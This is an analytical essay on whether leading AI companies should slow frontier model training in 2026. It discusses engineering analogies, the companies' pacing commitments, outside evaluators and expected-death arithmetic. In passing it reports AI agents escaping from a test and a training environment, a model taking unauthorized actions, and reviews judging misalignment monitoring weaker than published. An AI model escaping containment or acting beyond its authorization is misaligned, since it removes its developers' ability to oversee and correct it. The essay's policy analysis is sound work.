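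The analysis also deals mainly with what people might do with AI, not what AI might do by itself. A bomb stays in storage until someone moves it, but OpenAI's agents found their own way out of a test. An agreement between governments about their own conduct would not have stopped the agents.

### Apollo and ordinary engineering

In 2021 Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that AI would be safe enough if developers adopted the practices common in other engineering professions. He called rejecting those practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of very smart people had ever made. The following year he called for a specification of AI behaviour, hundreds of pages long, with acceptable error rates for each area of use.

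Achiam was confident partly because he thought the danger was very low. *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* quotes his estimate of a one-in-a-million chance that everyone would be dead within ten years. It counters that ordinary practices are necessary but probably not sufficient, and that no forecast on this subject could be reliable to one part in a million.

Byrnes used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a probe that flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each device had to do, such as report a measurement at fixed intervals within a certain error, and they knew what heat and vibration it would face. They could calculate from the properties of its parts how the whole device would perform, and they checked those calculations against detailed laboratory measurements. The solar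 instrument worked on its first real attempt, although no one could have tested it near the Sun beforehand.

Byrnes argues that nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs companies. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, no one could have told him how to run a cloud computing business, because that kind of business did not exist. An AI that could invent such a business would be valuable because its owners had not worked out in advance what it should do.

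One answer is to specify only what the AI must not do. Byrnes replies that a clever system told to obey the letter of a list would find loopholes, while one that could reliably obey the spirit would need only a one-line list. That is a good reason not to rely on a list for safety, but testers can still use a long list to decide what to check, and the public can use it to hold a company to its promises. AI companies already write long specifications for their current models, and these seem to work fairly well. Byrnes worries that they may stop working when conditions change, just as a car that is 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry test track may fail the first time someone drives it fast in freezing rain.

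Byrnes calls engineering practice the bare minimum for making anything work the first time, and thinks that AI able to seize lasting power would have to work the first time. He and Achiam therefore agree that engineering practice is important, but they disagree about whether anyone yet knows how to apply it to such a system. Byrnes's argument on that point is stronger. He blames the companies racing to build AI that they cannot engineer to this standard.

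Some engineering practices don't require a full understanding of the machine. One is investigating accidents and near misses, which MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former risk specialist at ExxonMobil, lists among the methods of reliability engineering. AI developers can investigate a near miss without a complete theory of how their models work.

Independent testing is another practice worth borrowing. In Apollo, people other than the contractor that built a system also judged whether it worked, and review boards could halt progress, according to *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*. The same essay describes what can go wrong when managers trust their own figures. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Challenger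 was lost on the programme's twenty-fifth flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 1 in 4,000 on the managers' figure and 22 percent on the engineers'. An outsider with the power to stop launches could have demanded evidence for the managers' figure without knowing how to build a shuttle.

The essay's main example from AI is Anthropic's use of Claude Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to fix the software for testing that same model. Anthropic disclosed this and said it was monitoring the risk. The essay recommends that a separate team check such repairs with a different model or without AI, which any company could do now.

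Using several AI systems to check one another might help too, but copies of the same model may all miss the same faults.

Outside testers would face the same difficulties as the company's own, so their approval wouldn't prove that a system was safe. They are more useful for stopping a launch that the company would otherwise persuade itself to go ahead with, but they need legal authority to do that. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states.

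### Comparisons that make people too cautious

A frightening comparison can also lead people to reject something useful. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) write that nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, but that its association with nuclear weapons and public fear of radiation reduced public trust in it and greatly slowed its spread. An ordinary power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb, because its fuel is not enriched enough. Where countries burned coal instead, the air pollution killed people.

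The figure of 11 leaves out Chernobyl, and public fear may have helped keep it low by encouraging strict regulation. Even so, the atomic bomb was the wrong guide to the danger of reactors, and it would be the wrong guide to the danger of many AI systems. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays can do serious harm, but doctors can check its results against their own and stop using it if it does badly. For a hospital deciding whether to use such a program, a drug trial is a more useful comparison than the bomb.

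Comparing AI to the bomb can also encourage people to take more risk. Fortune (2025) reports that the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project" and would win the global AI race. It also describes a paper in which Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and his co-authors warn against treating AI development as such a race. Wright's comparison assumes that one country can finish first and then control the result. The United States kept its monopoly on the bomb for only four years, even though a bomb is much harder to copy than an AI model.

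Chessen and Martell would rather model a national AI programme on Apollo, which was public and run by civilians. They hope this would win public trust and make conflict with China less likely. These are good reasons to prefer an open programme to a secret one, but they have little to do with whether the technology is safe. Apollo put a few volunteers at risk on each flight, and the harm from a failed mission could not spread to the people watching.

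Past false alarms can also be misleading. Fears about recombinant DNA were exaggerated, but that doesn't show that fears about AI are too. Biologists could safely test whether their fears were justified by using bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory, whereas AI developers have no comparable way to make a capable system harmless if it escapes.

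## Applying the steps to AI developers' choices in 2026

Suppose that at the end of 2026 the head of a leading AI company has to decide whether to keep training stronger general-purpose AI at the present pace. The company could instead spend longer on each model, pause for some months, or stop until somebody can show that the next model would be safe. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down at times during the year and explained why, so there is real evidence for each of the questions.

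### What the companies promised and did

In February, Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training if its models became too capable for the company to be certain they were safe. Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in making such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

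*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by employees of AI companies, asked for tools to slow AI down but did not commit any company to using them. Its website lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and senior staff at Google.

The companies then began to slow down on their own, mostly after accidents. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after one escaped from a test. According to Kahn (2026), the pause lasted two weeks. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) describes a similar response at Anthropic, which moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set security conditions before it could go back.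 *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused again in September after an agent escaped from a training environment.

Also in September, the heads of both companies began calling for a wider slowdown. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, talked to staff about a voluntary pause alongside rival companies (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). He also told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards. Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

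Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November. By then Anthropic had made three specific commitments:

- Outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the first six came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.
- For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use it in research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment.
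- Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and to protect its weights (the numbers a thief would need to run the model). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that the company would extend the delay if necessary and that no security incident had prompted it.

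Amodei thinks the law should require a much longer wait than 14 days. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a government agency extend it.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI had also signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the access Altman promised in September.

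Google and Meta had made fewer specific promises, though both joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a trial assessment early in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might escape their control.

### Why the risk was low in July

The worst failure, losing control of AI that resists correction, would not be contained. The signatories of the July statement feared that capabilities would grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They work for the companies concerned, so a company can hardly dismiss that outcome as speculation by outsiders.

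The best evidence on how likely a catastrophe was comes from Anthropic's assessment and METR's reviews of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from known misalignment. The report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

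Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models could not do enough damage, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had proved reliable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

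A company can rely on a model being too weak to cause a catastrophe only until it builds a more capable one. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 1 in 20 chance that it would try and the safeguards would fail. The risk is then 1 in 20,000. If the next model has a 1 in 2 chance of being capable enough, the risk with the same training and safeguards is 1 in 40. To bring it back to 1 in 20,000, the company would have to make its training and safeguards 500 times less likely to fail. A developer could therefore be right about the risk in July and badly wrong about it the following summer, even if its safety work had not got any worse.

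AI models are improving so quickly that a safety argument made in July is out of date by December. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) examines how long a skilled person would need for the tasks, mostly in software, that AI completes half the time. For the best public models, this length had reached up to 27 hours and was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it more than doubles between mid-July and the end of November and grows tenfold in a year, though that need not make a model ten times as dangerous.

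AI is also doing more of the work that makes AI stronger. In *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Kahn (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. Anthropic reviews the danger from this automation separately. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic set as an early warning. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that capabilities and behaviour change suddenly as models grow.

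The evidence therefore supports a claim of low risk only for the models of July 2026, but the company has to decide about their successors.

### A limit that nobody has set

Next, the company has to compare the risk with a limit, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published one. Amodei does not give a probability for the "very small" risks he thinks possible, so an outsider can't tell whether he means Scott Aaronson's 2 percent or the three in a million attributed to Arthur Compton.

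OpenAI wants to express its limits in terms of capability instead, and favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so stronger models have lower scores. The score takes little compute to calculate, and developers can compare it across models tested on the same text. But two models with the same score could pose very different levels of danger, since one might have far better safeguards or much more training in acting on its own.

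Altman and Brockman say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is sensible, because developers can't correct a model in time if they can't see what it is doing. But Constantin notes that they don't say where the limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Until they do, the principle doesn't restrict which models OpenAI can train.

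Anthropic's old promise had the opposite fault, because it required a certainty about safety that nobody knew how to reach. Dropping it was understandable, but Anthropic could have replaced it with a limit on the probability of catastrophe that was hard but possible to meet. Without such a limit, a company can describe each new model's risk as low even as the risk rises.

### What short delays cost and buy

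Amodei feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Delaying AI might therefore lead to many deaths, but the number depends on how long the delay postpones the cures.

Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used their model of AI progress to estimate how long each measure would delay more powerful AI. Lifland stresses that the figures for the waiting periods are the middle of a wide range.

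| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up after each new model | About 2 weeks to AI that fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all office work |
| Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to AI that fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all office work |
| Anthropic's six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

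The six-week delay achieves so little because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods and existing models in the meantime, and they make up most of the lost time once the new run starts. Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low.

If cures arrive on the same timetable as dangerous capabilities, a measure that delays those capabilities briefly will delay the cures by the same short time. If advanced AI would prevent one in ten of the world's 170,000 daily deaths, a three-day delay would lead to 51,000 deaths. That is about the number of expected deaths from a 6 in a million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. Better security and alignment would therefore justify the delay if they reduced the chance of such a catastrophe by more than 6 in a million.

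Even if the six-week delay held back everything by the full six weeks, it would cause about 714,000 deaths, the same expected toll as a 1 in 11,000 risk of killing everyone. For the longest delay in the table, five months, the equivalent risk is about 1 in 3,100. Amodei has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 percent, so anyone who roughly shares his view should accept delays of this length if they reduce that chance even slightly. The calculation leaves out what rivals do during the delay.

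Whether the delays help depends on how the company uses the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that companies still seemed to lack "serious preventative controls". He wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify, instead of the companies' "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Moving 150 engineers to security is a real sacrifice with a clear purpose. The pretraining delay is harder to judge from outside. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement, and a reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Evaluators with the same access as employees could check whether that was the case.

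A 14-day wait is too short for much safety research, though it could let a company find obvious faults in a model before relying on it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that such waits would give humanity 84 extra days if six more generations of models separate us from AI that nobody can stop. He used the figure to show how inadequate the offer is, but it overstates the delay because he assumed that all progress stops during each wait. Researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is probably why Lifland's estimates are only two to four weeks.

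### Rivals that also say they want to slow down

Much of the case for keeping up the pace depends on how close competitors are. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up a large part of a company's lead over its American rivals but little of the country's lead over China. A law that delayed every American company by five months would keep their order roughly the same, but it could use up the country's whole lead if the shortest estimates of that lead are right.

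In the discussion of StanislavKrym's post, another reader defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. The reader argued that stopping unilaterally is a bad bet if AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it and a 60 percent chance when anyone else does.

Anthropic may not finish first even if it stays in the race, which weakens the argument for staying. Suppose it is one of three equally fast companies, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent if Anthropic wins and 40 percent if another company does. The overall risk is then about 33 percent if Anthropic stays and 40 percent if it drops out, so staying lowers the risk by about seven percentage points. But if Anthropic's presence makes the other two hurry, and this adds more than seven points to the risk, the world would be safer without it. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

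Amodei thinks this is worthwhile because a leading company can draw its competitors towards better practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He says that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, those companies take more interest in it. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is another example. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can have this influence to some extent even if it isn't in the lead. If so, the need to influence competitors is a reason to stay near the front, but a poor reason to refuse a delay of a few months.

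The claim that American rivals would never slow down is also weaker now. OpenAI paused twice, says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and has asked for shared rules. The obstacle may be agreeing on the details. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman described to employees three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, and suggests that getting every leading developer to accept one will be difficult. Amodei says some kinds of cooperation between competitors are legally risky without government support.

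There is less evidence about China. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline could help both countries respond to an accident, but it would not limit what either builds.

### Who has agreed to the risk

Governments have so far left most of the decision to the companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Lotz writes that American states have led on regulation and that calls for new federal restrictions are growing.

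Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing. The government could also block a company from training or releasing a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects arguments over every use of it, because the science of assessing these risks is so poor.

Evaluators inside companies give the public a better view than it had, but they differ in how much they can see and disclose. For the October review, METR read only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. METR's staff then got much deeper access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but this time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the staff found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted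 to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a legitimate worry, but without the evidence, outsiders have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the July incident, thinks the science is not yet developed enough to talk of auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that scientists who gain nothing from faster progress can judge it.

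Nobody has asked the rest of the world whether it accepts the risk, and no American law could fix that. A company can't either, but it can at least avoid weakening existing rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic that would have overridden much state law. Amodei has since accepted that the company could have handled the bill better, and now says states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

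### Where the positions part

People who disagree about the pace agree on more of these questions than their conclusions suggest. Amodei, Lifland and Häggström all think that the worst failure would be catastrophic and that the present pace is too fast.

Amodei disagrees with the other two about how much careful work can achieve. He says developers can change the odds of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice. He also says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), calls Amodei's view of careful work the "operational excellence" theory and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it, though he accepts that good practice solves most of the problems with today's systems. METR's October review credits the low risk mainly to the models' limits, so it gives Amodei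 less support than he needs.

The AI Futures Project backs many of Amodei's measures but doubts that an extra year or two would be enough. It therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and raced ahead, the project would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing the race. It agrees with Amodei on that last point.

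Unlike both of them, Häggström holds that someone on course to destroy the world must take any chance to delay or prevent it, whatever competitors do. He compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 is not enough and the driver has to stop. He supports a campaign urging companies to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". His position is strongest if a company that stopped would persuade others to do the same, or if every developer is about equally dangerous, and weakest if a much more reckless developer would quickly take the company's place.

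Opponents of slowing down usually disagree with all three about the harm from delay, China, or giving officials power to decide. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases soon may count every month of delay as millions of deaths, as in Bostrom's model. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. Kahn replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Sacks has a point that a slow licensing office could hold up harmless products, but Amodei's proposed rules would apply mainly to the most advanced models.

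OpenAI takes a position between the camps. Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" for science, medicine and national security, yet say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. OpenAI can honour both statements only if it can recognise when it must stop, and it has not yet said when that would be.

Given the evidence available in late 2026, a leading AI company cannot justify training stronger models at the present pace. The strongest reason to think its models are safe is that they are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and each new model weakens that reason. Even a small reduction in the risk would be worth far more than what the company would lose by delaying a few months, and its main American competitor says it wants to slow down too. The company should at least adopt the delay of 60 to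 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone, and let its evaluators publish more of their findings.

The evidence doesn't yet show whether it should go further and stop. That depends on how fast safety research would progress and on whether China would also hold back. Nobody will learn much about what China would do until the United States offers an agreement that both sides could verify.
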